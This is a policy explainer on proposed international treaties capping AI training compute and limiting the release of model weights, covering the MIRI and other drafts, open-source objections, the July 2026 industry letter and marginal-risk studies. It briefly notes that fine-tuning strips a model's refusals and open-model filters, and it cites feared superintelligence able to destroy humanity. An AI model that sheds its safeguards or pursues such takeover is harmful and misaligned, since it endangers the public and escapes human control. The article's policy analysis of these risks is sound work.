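# Open-source objections to binding international limits on releasing AI model weights

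## What would a binding international limit on releasing weights forbid?

Since 2023, researchers and campaign groups have drafted international agreements that would restrict the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models in every country. Some drafts would ban developers from publishing such models for anyone to download, and others would ban training them at all. Open-source developers and their allies object to both kinds of rule, arguing that they would shield the largest companies from competition, concentrate power, divide the world into states with and without advanced AI, slow research, restrict speech, require surveillance, and leave decisions to an unaccountable body. They have mostly made these arguments against national rules. How far the arguments apply to a treaty depends on what it would forbid, which varies considerably between drafts.

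### What publishing weights means

A modern AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts them repeatedly until the model predicts text or performs tasks well. Anyone with the finished weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model.

Companies that sell closed models keep the weights on their own servers. Customers send requests through an application programming interface (API), and the company's computers run the model and return the answers. Because every request passes through the company, it can log or refuse requests, close a customer's account or withdraw the model. Once a company publishes the weights, people can run the model without going through the company. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) treats weights as "widely available" when the public can download them from the internet or get them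 another way. It names Meta, Google, Microsoft, Stability AI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI and EleutherAI among the developers that have released weights, though not always those of their most advanced models.

Someone who downloads the weights can run the model privately, with no outside filter and no log on anyone else's machine. They can also fine-tune it, which means continuing its training on a small set of new examples. According to *Beyond the Threshold*, an Effective Altruism Forum post on rules about computing power, fine-tuning a model for harmful skills in a particular domain costs many orders of magnitude less than training it. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Whether or not they alter the model, they can copy the weights and share them.

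Copying makes a release permanent. A developer that regrets publishing can take the file off its own site and change the licence for future users, but it has no access to the copies on other people's computers, which work as well as the original.

"Open-weight" and "open-source" mean different things, though news reports often use them interchangeably. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. Open-source AI comes with everything a person needs to use, study, modify and share the system, which means the weights, the training code and information about the data. The difference matters because several of the drafts restrict the publication of training methods but not of weights.

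Nearly every proposal uses two more terms. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and a training run's total FLOP measures how much computation went into it. A capability threshold is a cutoff that a regulator sets based on what a model can do, such as whether it gives a novice real help with a biological weapon.

### A release limit and a training cap

A release limit forbids publishing the weights of certain models. It differs from a training cap, which forbids training any model with more than a set amount of computation, whether or not the developer plans to publish its weights.

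OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120B in 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training the model took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Under a release limit that covered a model of this size, OpenAI could still train it, use it internally, improve it and sell access to it through an API, but could not publish its weights. It could perhaps also let selected researchers study the model on OpenAI's own servers, which is called structured access. A training cap of 10^24 FLOP would forbid training the model at all. OpenAI could train only a smaller model, with about a fifth of the computation, but the cap would allow it to publish that model's weights.

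A release limit therefore stops open developers but leaves closed ones in business, so critics can object that closed companies would go on selling what nobody else may give away. They would need a different argument against a training cap, because closed companies would have to stop training large models too.

For small models, however, a release limit can forbid more than a cap on training compute. Suppose a laboratory uses 10^22 FLOP to train a small model on data about pathogens. A cap at 10^24 FLOP would let the laboratory train and publish the model, but a release limit with a capability threshold might forbid publishing it. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, a survey of options for the US government, gives models trained on biological data as a case where restricting weights could make biological weapons harder to develop.

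Release limits and training caps also apply at different times, which affects what a regulator can measure. A release limit applies to a finished model, so an agency can test the model first and base the limit on the results. A training cap has to apply before there is a model to test. Scher and colleagues write that they would rather limit training by capability, but that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before training it, so they use FLOP as a stand-in.

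A release limit could also allow developers to publish weights under certain conditions. NTIA describes one version in which an agency reviews and approves model licences before the developer releases the weights, and others in which access widens in stages. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release that depend on demonstrated safety. All of these rules govern publication, but most of the treaty drafts regulate something else.

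### What the MIRI draft forbids

The most detailed text is the one by Scher and colleagues, which the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the race to superhuman AI, published in November 2025. Its purpose is to prevent artificial superintelligence (ASI), which Article II defines as AI with enough superhuman cognitive ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. In Article I each party undertakes not to develop or deploy ASI, and not to permit activities that "materially advance" toward it. Articles II and IV turn that undertaking into numbers:

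- Up to 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a model without telling the coalition. Sixteen H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to do this much computation.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government must report the run in advance, with the training code, the data and an estimate of the computation. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both approve it in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
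- Above 10^24 FLOP, the parties ban training. The same sixteen chips would need two years to get there.
- For models that existed before the agreement, the parties ban any further training run above 10^23 FLOP. Smaller runs on these models are legal, with approval if they exceed 10^22.

The coalition's technical staff could change these figures and grant exemptions, subject to an American or Chinese veto.

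The ban starts below the training compute that leading open-weight developers had already used when MIRI published the draft. According to Scher and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train DeepSeek-V3 and about 4 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-R1, and it published the weights of both. The ban would forbid training any new model on that scale, open or closed. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account from May 2026, adds that about 30 models had passed 10^25 FLOP by 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4.

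None of the draft's fifteen articles forbids publishing weights. The draft restricts release only indirectly, through its limits on training and research, and nothing in the text stops a developer who trains a permitted model from putting it online. Four provisions come close to the subject, and objectors could reasonably worry about how a future authority would interpret them.

Article VIII, on restricted research, comes closest. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train in 2025 would take 10^24 in 2027, which a fixed cap would allow. The article therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as work on better AI chips and on methods for spreading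 training across sites outside monitored facilities. A division of the coalition's technical body would classify this research as "Controlled", which governments must monitor, or "Banned". Paragraph 4 prohibits parties from sharing Banned Research, including by "teaching", "publishing" or "hosting" it.

A file of weights is not obviously research in this sense. If the developer trained the model with approved techniques, it is hard to see what banned discovery the file would disclose. Someone who publishes only weights therefore probably does not violate Article VIII, but someone who publishes a complete open-source system, including a new and more efficient training method, may be publishing exactly what the article bans. On this reading, the draft treats complete open-source releases more harshly than weights-only releases, a burden on open-source AI that is easy to miss if one searches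 the text for the word "weights".

Article I is vaguer. A government could claim that its general undertaking forbids publishing a strong model, because publication "materially advances" the world toward ASI by letting others build on the model. Article II also leaves room for the coalition to elaborate later on the definition of "dangerous AI activities". Neither provision limits releases as it stands, but a later authority might use either as a basis for adding a limit.

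The approval procedure in Article IV might also restrict the release of weights. Inspectors may withhold approval for a training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, or require modifications. It is unclear whether they could approve a run on the condition that the developer keeps the weights private. The surrounding paragraphs concern training code, data and techniques, which suggests that inspectors could not impose this condition.

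Article XIII, on testing, instead suggests that owners still decide who gets their models. It lets the coalition evaluate models from declared training runs, but gives parties no access to models they did not train "except when granted access by the model owner".

The reason for the omission is that Scher and colleagues want governments to stop training before it produces a dangerous model. After that point, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training, and such controls would be more invasive. If the cap works, no new model will be dangerous enough for its publication to matter. This reasoning is weaker for existing models, as Scher and colleagues partly concede. In their notes to Article IV, they write that many models above the cap will already have open weights by the time an agreement takes effect, and that preventing people from using them is not feasible.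 They think governments can prevent large modifications, so they propose a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training. Sixteen H100s would need about ten weeks to reach it, by the same arithmetic as before. As worded, the limit applies to each run, so several groups could each add a smaller run to the same published model without breaking it.

The draft agreement says less about closed models trained before it takes effect. Suppose a company has trained a model with 10^26 FLOP and kept the weights private. Read literally, the draft would let the company publish them after the agreement takes effect, because the training cap does not apply to finished training and the weights are arguably not research. The draft would then forbid anyone to train such a model again but allow the release of the existing one, which cannot be what its drafters intend. In August 2025 they judged that existing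 models did not obviously seem capable enough for their use to substantially speed up the creation of superintelligence. Developers have trained stronger models since. As governments wait, the stock of old models becomes more dangerous, and the case for adding a release clause to the draft grows stronger.

### What the other texts forbid

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. The book's website has its own draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Using the same thresholds as the MIRI draft, it would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, require reporting from 10^22, and ban further training of older models above 10^23. A new international agency would run the system, and a developer could treat 30 days without a response as approval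 unless the agency asked for more time.

The book's version also has no clause on releasing weights, but its research article is broader than the MIRI draft's. The MIRI draft restricts research that would materially advance toward ASI or undermine verification, and does not restrict application-specific work. The book's version restricts any improvement to the methods behind frontier models that makes AI development, deployment or use more efficient. It also names training methods "optimized for use on widely available or consumer hardware". Much of what open-source developers do with published weights fits this description. A method for compressing a large model until it runs on a home computer would arguably count as Restricted Research. If the agency classed it as Banned, nobody could publish it, though people could still download the weights.

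The treaty draft that goes furthest toward a limit on release is older. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) also starts from 10^24 FLOP, but its Article II commits states to prohibit the "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use" of systems above that line. These terms cover weights without naming them. A developer who puts weights online for download is transferring the system, a person who keeps them on a disk possesses it, and a person who runs them uses it. The treaty therefore combines a training cap with a release limit and a ban on holding what others have released. Article II also makes no exception for models that existed before the treaty. Read literally, it would make everyone with a copy of DeepSeek-V3 an offender and oblige their governments to try to stop them, whereas Scher and colleagues give up on preventing the use of released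 models.

Miotti's draft also sets a threshold below the cap, at 10^21 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which reporting begins in the MIRI draft. Any entity "developing or using" a system between this threshold and the cap must show that it follows appropriate safeguards, and his examples include information security requirements. This rule doesn't ban publication, but a regulator might use it to do so, since a developer can hardly keep weights secure and publish them too. Because the rule covers "using" a system, it also applies to people who trained nothing, such as a hobbyist with a downloaded model. Article IV, on emergencies, requires states to be able to stop a dangerous model from spreading, and Miotti's example is withdrawing access to the API. That would work for a closed model, but there is no access to withdraw once the weights are published, which may be why he includes possession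 in the main prohibition.

Other treaty proposals also cap training. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and adds one based on a compute threshold for development.

The remaining texts are advocacy plans without the clause-by-clause wording of a treaty. *A Narrow Path*, by the campaign group ControlAI, calls for a treaty. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a critique of how such a treaty would fare in China, describes the treaty's aims as covering the technical pathways to misaligned superintelligence and setting up institutions to keep the rules stable worldwide. Those aims concern development and don't determine whether a given model's weights may be published.

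PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier development, lists limits on publishing training algorithms, though not weights, among its long-term policies. It expects the cost of training a potentially superintelligent model to fall to a few thousand dollars, perhaps on consumer hardware, at which point tracking large chip purchases would no longer work. Article VIII of the MIRI draft follows the same reasoning. PauseAI would also hold a model's creators liable for crimes that people commit with it. A company that sells access could respond by monitoring its customers, but a developer who publishes weights has no way to monitor users, so strict liability could deter release about as well as a ban would.

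The clearest proposal for a release limit comes from a plan for one country, the United States. Harris, Harris and Beall (2024), of the consultancy Gladstone AI, wrote *Defense in Depth* for review by the US State Department, which did not adopt their views as its own. The Decoder's *Ban on open source AI models*, relaying a TIME article, reports that they recommend banning the open-sourcing of advanced models' weights, with possible jail time for violations, and that they expected the recommendation to be unpopular. In the plan's executive summary, they call the supply chain for advanced AI especially prone to proliferation, "particularly in the case of open-access AI models". They propose export controls and a US regulator with licensing powers there, but do not list a ban on publishing weights.

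The plan still matters for a treaty because Harris and colleagues want the United States to build a domestic regime first and then extend it abroad, with safeguards in international law and an International AI Agency to verify compliance. If Congress banned publishing weights as part of that regime, American negotiators would presumably propose the same ban internationally. This is the most plausible way for a pure release limit, one that leaves closed developers free to train, to become an international rule. Open-source developers have most reason to fear this kind of limit. An objection to a US proposal of this kind applies to an international copy with little change, but it needs more adaptation to apply to the MIRI draft.

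### Where diplomacy stands

As of early October 2026, no binding international limit on training or releasing models appears to be under negotiation. Campaigners and researchers wrote the treaty drafts, and no government has taken responsibility for any of them. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt. MIRI responds in its summary that political will often seems absent until a crisis or a shift in public opinion produces it. That may be true, but it doesn't help predict when that will happen.

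Official US policy favors open models. The *2025 AI Action Plan* calls the decision whether to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer". It also commits the government to creating a supportive environment for open models, on the grounds that businesses with sensitive data and academic researchers depend on them and that they could become global standards with "geostrategic value". Because the US government sees American open models as a source of influence, it would have to reverse its policy to sign a treaty against releasing them.

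The closest thing to a step toward a binding limit came in September 2026. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue with China on what the American side calls "super intelligence", Axios reported that month. The arrangement has no enforcement or verification, and it does not limit what anyone may train or publish.

Scher and colleagues outline a path to their agreement in stages, and the September announcement resembles the early ones. Joint declarations would come first, followed by secure channels between senior officials and advance notice of large training runs. The two countries would negotiate a cap only in the third stage. None of the stages includes a limit on releasing weights. In a separate list of preparations that governments could begin now, Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States work with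 China on standards for open-weight models and their evaluation, with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks in mind. They do not say whether such standards should ever forbid a release.

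## Who objects, and to what?

Those who object to limits on open models include licence writers, researchers who publish models for free, companies that sell the chips and servers those models run on, and free-speech campaigners. Some of them would profit if they won. The national rules they have argued against are mostly American.

### The objectors and their interests

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is the nonprofit that decides which software licences count as open source, and it also maintains a definition of open-source AI. OSI sells no models, though it takes corporate sponsorship. The Linux Foundation, which hosts many shared software projects, is funded largely by membership fees from technology companies. In its July 2026 statement, *Openness Made All of This Possible*, OSI asks governments to label and evaluate open models and to pay for the datasets and maintenance behind them.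 Many of the models it defends there are only open-weight and don't meet its own definition. Because OSI promotes complete open-source releases, it has more to fear than most from Article VIII of the MIRI draft.

EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) are nonprofit research groups that publish data and code along with their weights. They exist to work openly, though openness earns them no sales. Mozilla, the nonprofit whose subsidiary makes the Firefox browser, has campaigned for open AI since 2023 and invests in startups. Hugging Face, which often appears beside these three, is a company that runs the main site for sharing models, so a release limit would take away some of the site's most popular models.

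Nvidia has the clearest commercial interest. It sells chips to almost everyone who runs AI, and if thousands of organizations run their own models, it has thousands of customers instead of a few very large ones. Cloud companies can rent out open models that they did not pay to train. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks as examples. Mistral, a French developer, has built much of its business on open models. Meta earns most of its money from advertising, so it loses less by giving a model away than a company that depends on API fees would. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, has invested in Mistral and in many startups that build on other people's models.

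Some companies want to keep using the open models they already have. DoorDash routes some internal tasks through Kimi, a Chinese open model, according to The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The coding company Anysphere, which SpaceX has bought, built one of its models on a version of Kimi. DoorDash and SpaceX both signed the industry letter of July 2026.

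Civil-liberties groups have no product at stake. The Electronic Frontier Foundation has long argued in court that code is speech. The Center for Democracy & Technology joined Mozilla in March 2024 in urging the US commerce secretary to protect openness in AI.

The companies on the other side have interests too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to closed models, and The State of AI, a small news site, points out that all three would benefit if Washington restricted foreign open-weight competitors. These interests don't settle who is right, but they make a long list of corporate signatures weak evidence for either side, since most signatories would have signed whether or not the safety arguments were sound.

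### Mozilla's statement and the fight over SB 1047

Mozilla published a joint statement on AI safety and openness on October 31, 2023, the day before governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. Its signatories, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that public scrutiny makes technology safer and that hasty regulation could concentrate power in a few companies. They took no position on a treaty, although they were addressing an international meeting.

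The next fight was over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers to write safety plans for models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and $100 million to train, and to be able to shut those models down. Open developers objected that nobody can shut down a copy on someone else's computer. The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, then limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz still opposed the bill, partly because developers might be liable for what others did with altered copies. OpenAI also opposed it and warned that engineers would leave California, an early version of the argument that restrictions move development elsewhere. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

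Supporters of regulation concluded that no exemption would satisfy these opponents. The blogger thezvi makes this complaint in *AI #179 Part 2* about a later bill. By his account, the bill places heavy restrictions on closed laboratories and none on open models, yet its critics still describe it as an attempt to kill open source. He thinks they want a law that no legislature can write, one that deals with catastrophic risk and also lets anyone publish any model regardless of what the government finds. His criticism is fair of people who reject every conceivable rule. OSI's statement is milder and concedes that it is sensible to seek "a more mindful approach" to developing and releasing these models.

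### The letter of July 24, 2026

On July 16, 2026, the Chinese startup Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights. It scored near the top of industry benchmarks and cost far less than comparable models, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models*. Four days later, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the US government might ban the most advanced Chinese models.

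US officials had tried to restrict Chinese open models before. In 2025 the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have cut off American access without a licence, and it circulated draft supply-chain rules aimed at Chinese open models. The White House considered an order that would have let US companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Colleagues who feared stifling innovation blocked all of these plans, but some of those colleagues, including the adviser Sriram Krishnan, had since left. David Sacks, an outside White House adviser, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. One of Axios' sources said those laboratories or their allies brought officials an idea for a ban every three to five months,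 though nobody outside those meetings can check this.

The evidence that K3 posed a security risk was weaker than the alarm suggested. In a joint evaluation published on July 23, the British and American government testing institutes found its cyber capabilities significantly below those of other frontier models, as Axios reported in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

The industry's answer came out the next day. Twenty-five organizations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), among them Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and Andreessen Horowitz. They make several arguments:

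- Open weights widen access, because startups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training one or paying frontier prices for every task.
- They create competition among model developers and also among the companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications.
- They give customers control over their own data and protect them from dependence on one provider.
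- They help defenders, who need models as capable as the attackers' and can find flaws that a closed company would miss.

The signatories also want to protect distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. They call it a widely used technique and ask lawmakers to deal with unlawful copying through "targeted legal and commercial frameworks".

They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including altered versions that are difficult to trace. They favor testing and "protections tied to real and demonstrated harms". That standard would be reasonable for closed models, which a company can withdraw. With published weights, however, dangerous copies are already out by the time harm is demonstrated, so the protections can only stop the next release, a problem the letter does not answer.

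It also does not mention China, as *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), an article from the Washington security think tank CNAS, observed. It does not mention a treaty either. The signatories ask policymakers to pay for computing power and shared datasets and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas".

Support for the letter grew quickly, from 235 signatories on August 2 (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026) to more than 270 a day later (Microsoft, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). OpenAI and Google, absent at first, joined within days. OpenAI had some stake in open models, having released its own in August 2025. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said then that he wanted the world to build on "an open AI stack created in the United States" (Fortune, *OpenAI’s open-source pivot shows how U.S. tech is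 trying to catch up*, 2025). The letter also doesn't commit anyone to publish anything, so the closed laboratories gave up little by signing.

The long list consists overwhelmingly of companies. It includes EleutherAI, but not OSI, Ai2 or any civil-liberties group.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic, which sells closed models and has published no weights, was the only leading laboratory that stayed off the list. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He writes that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect US companies from competition but would do nothing about misuse, because the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will have better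 AI than the United States. He considers it irrelevant to that danger whether the model is open, because the most dangerous one might be trained in secret and given to the Chinese army.

Amodei asks for three other measures: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, cracking down on "industrial-scale" distillation, and requiring safety testing for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also disputes the letter's claim about defenders, giving the example of biology, where an attack might take little time and a defense might take years.

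Mike Masnick, who edits the technology blog Techdirt, answered two days later with *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026), whose headline ends "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good". Much of his case concerns distillation, which he regards as learning from observed results, much as a model learns from books. He thinks it absurd for companies that trained on other people's writing to call it theft. The developer Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, says more bluntly that advocating what amounts to a ban is advocating a ban. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep* says more cautiously that mandatory testing and a distillation crackdown "could significantly restrict" open models.

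These critics' objection to the chip controls is their weakest, because the controls apply to Chinese laboratories whether or not they publish their weights and do not affect an open developer in Paris or Seattle. A crackdown on distillation could hurt open developers more broadly, depending on where the government draws the line between industrial copying and ordinary practice. Amodei and the signatories disagree less about distillation than they appear to, since he endorses the same targeted frameworks that they propose.

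The testing requirement could work as a release limit. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and each model could help someone make a pathogen if it had no safeguards. The closed company can pass a test by showing that its filters catch dangerous requests. Users can remove an open model's filters, so an honest tester has to judge that model without them. The same rule then lets the closed company sell its model and forbids the open company to publish. Amodei accepts the premise, writing that guardrails are very difficult to apply to open models, and he leaves it to testing to determine whether the extra risk is real and whether developers can reduce it. He is right that he has not asked for a ban on open weights as a category, but his critics are right that a mandatory test would probably forbid the strongest open models first if failing it blocks release.

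Some supporters of open models accept risk evaluations as a condition of release. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving leading US laboratories antitrust protection in return for publishing capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations.

### What the White House decided

The Trump administration chose a much weaker form of testing. Its executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A classified test of cyber capabilities determines which models qualify. Under Section 3(c), none of this may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance of the "development, publication, release,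 or distribution" of new models. The order does not mention open models.

The framework itself, which officials presented to companies on August 4, excludes them. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it defines a covered model as closed-source and states that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released them. The order confirms that the scheme is voluntary, but the evidence for the exclusion comes from unnamed people who attended the briefings, because the White House had not published the framework as of October 13, as Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions*. The exclusion may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told the industry they were considering extending the framework to open models.

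The decision gave the letter's signatories most of what they wanted from Washington, though some were unsure what it meant. Fortune (2026) found that even companies working with open weights did not know whether they could voluntarily submit a model. The decision also left the Chinese models that had started the argument outside the review. By November, US officials had not restricted those models, although they were considering a rule that would make American companies disclose when they use them. Officials had moved closer to Amodei's first request, with new limits on remote access to advanced US chips, as the Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) reported.

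### Objections to a treaty by name

Very few open-source developers have said anything in public about a treaty. Mozilla's statement, the July letter, and OSI's response to the reports about Chinese models do not discuss one. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, supports The ATOM Project, a campaign for national investment in American open models, but he does not appear to have addressed any of the treaty drafts.

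LeCun came closer in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months and asked governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. He declined to sign and argued publicly against the pause. The proposal was worldwide, but it concerned training, not the release of weights, and had no treaty text.

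The open-source side had an obvious opportunity to respond in July 2026. Four days after the date on the industry letter, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. One of them was Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, which had also signed the letter defending open weights. The two positions are compatible if pacing limits only automated research, but they would conflict if it came to limit the release of weights as well.

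Amodei's reply comes closer to an international rule than anything in the letter. He writes that testing would have to be global to work, with the Chinese Communist Party "on board", and he thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons may be possible because it is also in China's interest. None of the critics quoted above responds to his point about global testing, though such a system could lead to an international release limit.

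Most objections to a statute limiting weight releases also apply to a treaty, because they concern what people lose when they cannot download a model. A startup that loses control of its data under a statute would also lose it under a treaty. The arguments about competition, research and speech also apply, with adjustments. The argument about American leadership mostly does not, since a treaty would bind America's rivals as well. Much of the July letter would therefore not apply to a treaty, because it is a defense of the national advantage mentioned in its title.

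### Would development move abroad?

OSI argues that if the United States cut its developers off from open models, the worldwide exchange of methods and weights "would simply continue without them". Strong evidence supports this. The ATOM Project counts at least five Chinese laboratories that release open models as good as or better than the best American one. A US ban would not stop those laboratories from publishing or anyone else from building on their work, so it would disadvantage the United States and leave most of the risk in place.

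Some evidence suggests that customers move quickly. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) reported in July that US restrictions on access to the most advanced American models were accelerating companies' interest in open alternatives, though this is evidence of interest more than of completed switches. It is much less clear whether developers would relocate, since a laboratory needs chips and investors as well as permission.

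Advocates of a treaty accept most of this objection to a national ban, but see it as an argument for a treaty. PauseAI says a pause has to be global because countries and companies cannot be expected to give up a competitive advantage for long unless the others do the same. If every country able to train a frontier model joined, development could not move elsewhere.

The argument applies again if some capable country stays out, and it counts more against a release limit than against a training cap. A developer evading a training cap needs a country with a large supply of advanced chips, which other governments can try to monitor or block, while evading a release limit only requires a place to host a file. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 would be about 2.8 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. One uncooperative country, or one leak from a laboratory that trained its model legally,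 could make the weights available to everyone.

Much would therefore depend on China's participation. It signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023 and has joined safety talks with Washington, but its industry has consistently pursued open models, as Euronews (2026) reports. Masnick compares the likely winner among open models to Linux, the free operating system that much of the internet runs on. If he is right, a release limit would require China to stop releasing the models that are becoming infrastructure in other countries, while American companies could keep selling closed ones. A training cap would require comparable sacrifices from both countries, so Beijing might find it easier to accept.

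Harris and colleagues propose that the United States regulate at home first. Until other countries joined, which could take years, American open developers would face the national ban they already object to, and the argument that development moves abroad would apply in full.

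## How much danger do published weights add?

The July letter asked for protections tied to demonstrated harms. The objection behind that request, which applies to any national or international release limit, is that nobody has shown that publishing weights adds enough danger to justify forbidding it. Criminals wrote malware and looked up poisons long before anyone published a language model, and they can also get help from closed models when the filters fail. A ban would prevent only the harm that publication adds, so its advocates ought to measure that harm first.

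Researchers call the added harm "marginal risk." The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international expert review of the science, defines it as how much releasing a model increases risk beyond what "existing models or other technologies" already pose.

### Measuring it in six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose six steps for assessing the marginal risk of open models. Their co-authors include people from EleutherAI, Hugging Face, Meta, Mozilla and OSI, so the method comes partly from the open side. One of their own examples is an attacker who uses a model to find flaws in software:

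1. *Identify the threat.* The attackers could be lone hackers, small groups or governments, and they want to automate the search for flaws that they can exploit.
2. *Describe the risk without open models.* An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. Attackers already have free tools for the search, including programs that feed software odd inputs until it breaks.
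3. *Describe the existing defenses.* Companies protect their systems in layers, run the same search tools themselves and pay outsiders who report flaws.
4. *Look for evidence that open models add risk.* In early 2024 Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with an open model. A closed company can watch its customers, but looking for flaws is also what honest security staff do, so the company may not recognize an attacker.
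5. *Ask how easily defenders could respond.* They can use the models too, and they have better access to their own systems than an attacker does.
6. *State the assumptions.* The analysis assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and will use them, and that stronger models won't tip the balance toward attackers.

They concluded that open models added little risk of this kind. Using the same steps, they reached the opposite conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. People had adapted open image models to depict specific victims, and filters that a company can enforce on a closed model are easy to get around in an open one. This is the clearest harm from open weights that they found, yet most of the treaty drafts would do little about it, because many of the models involved run on a phone or laptop and are probably too small to reach a threshold written for frontier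 models.

Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found the risk analysis incomplete in six. They add that the six aren't necessarily wrong, but don't establish an increase in risk on their own. That was a fair criticism of anyone who cited those studies in 2024 as proof that open models were dangerous, though a risk that nobody has measured properly may still be large.

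The framework has gaps, most of which the paper acknowledges. It offers no way to weigh benefits against risks, and it can't cover dangers nobody has thought of. The paper also leaves out scenarios in which AI takes over, which it calls speculative. The MIRI draft is meant to prevent those scenarios, so objectors who cite the framework against it are relying on a study that did not examine the danger in question.

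### The American finding of July 2024

The US government adopted the same idea in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), written after the agency received 332 public comments. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if open models posed more of it than closed models of the same kind, more than other technologies and smaller models, and more than the open models already in circulation.

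NTIA wrote that no model at the time, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It found the added risk of cyberattacks unclear and thought phishing might be the most significant part of that risk in the near term. It concluded that the evidence was insufficient either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It recommended that the government monitor the risks, track how quickly open models catch up with closed ones, and prepare to restrict access if necessary.

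That finding is about the models of mid-2024, so it can't settle the question for those of late 2026. NTIA also warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might appear only after developers had released the models.

The third comparison can hide risk that builds up over successive releases. Suppose each new open model raises an attacker's chance of success by one percentage point over the last. After ten releases the chance has risen by ten points, but a regulator who assessed each model only against its predecessor might never find a reason to act. NTIA saw part of this problem and cautioned that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another one.

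NTIA was considering American policy. A national ban prevents little harm if foreign laboratories publish similar models anyway. A treaty that every capable country obeyed would prevent all the extra harm that open access causes compared with closed access, so the marginal-risk objection is weaker against such a treaty than against a national ban.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers have since measured the lag that NTIA wanted the government to track. The most detailed public figures for cyberattacks come from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in July 2026. AISI tested two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones that needed only a general technical background to ones that typically needed ten years of security experience.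 With five attempts per task, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched one released five months before it.

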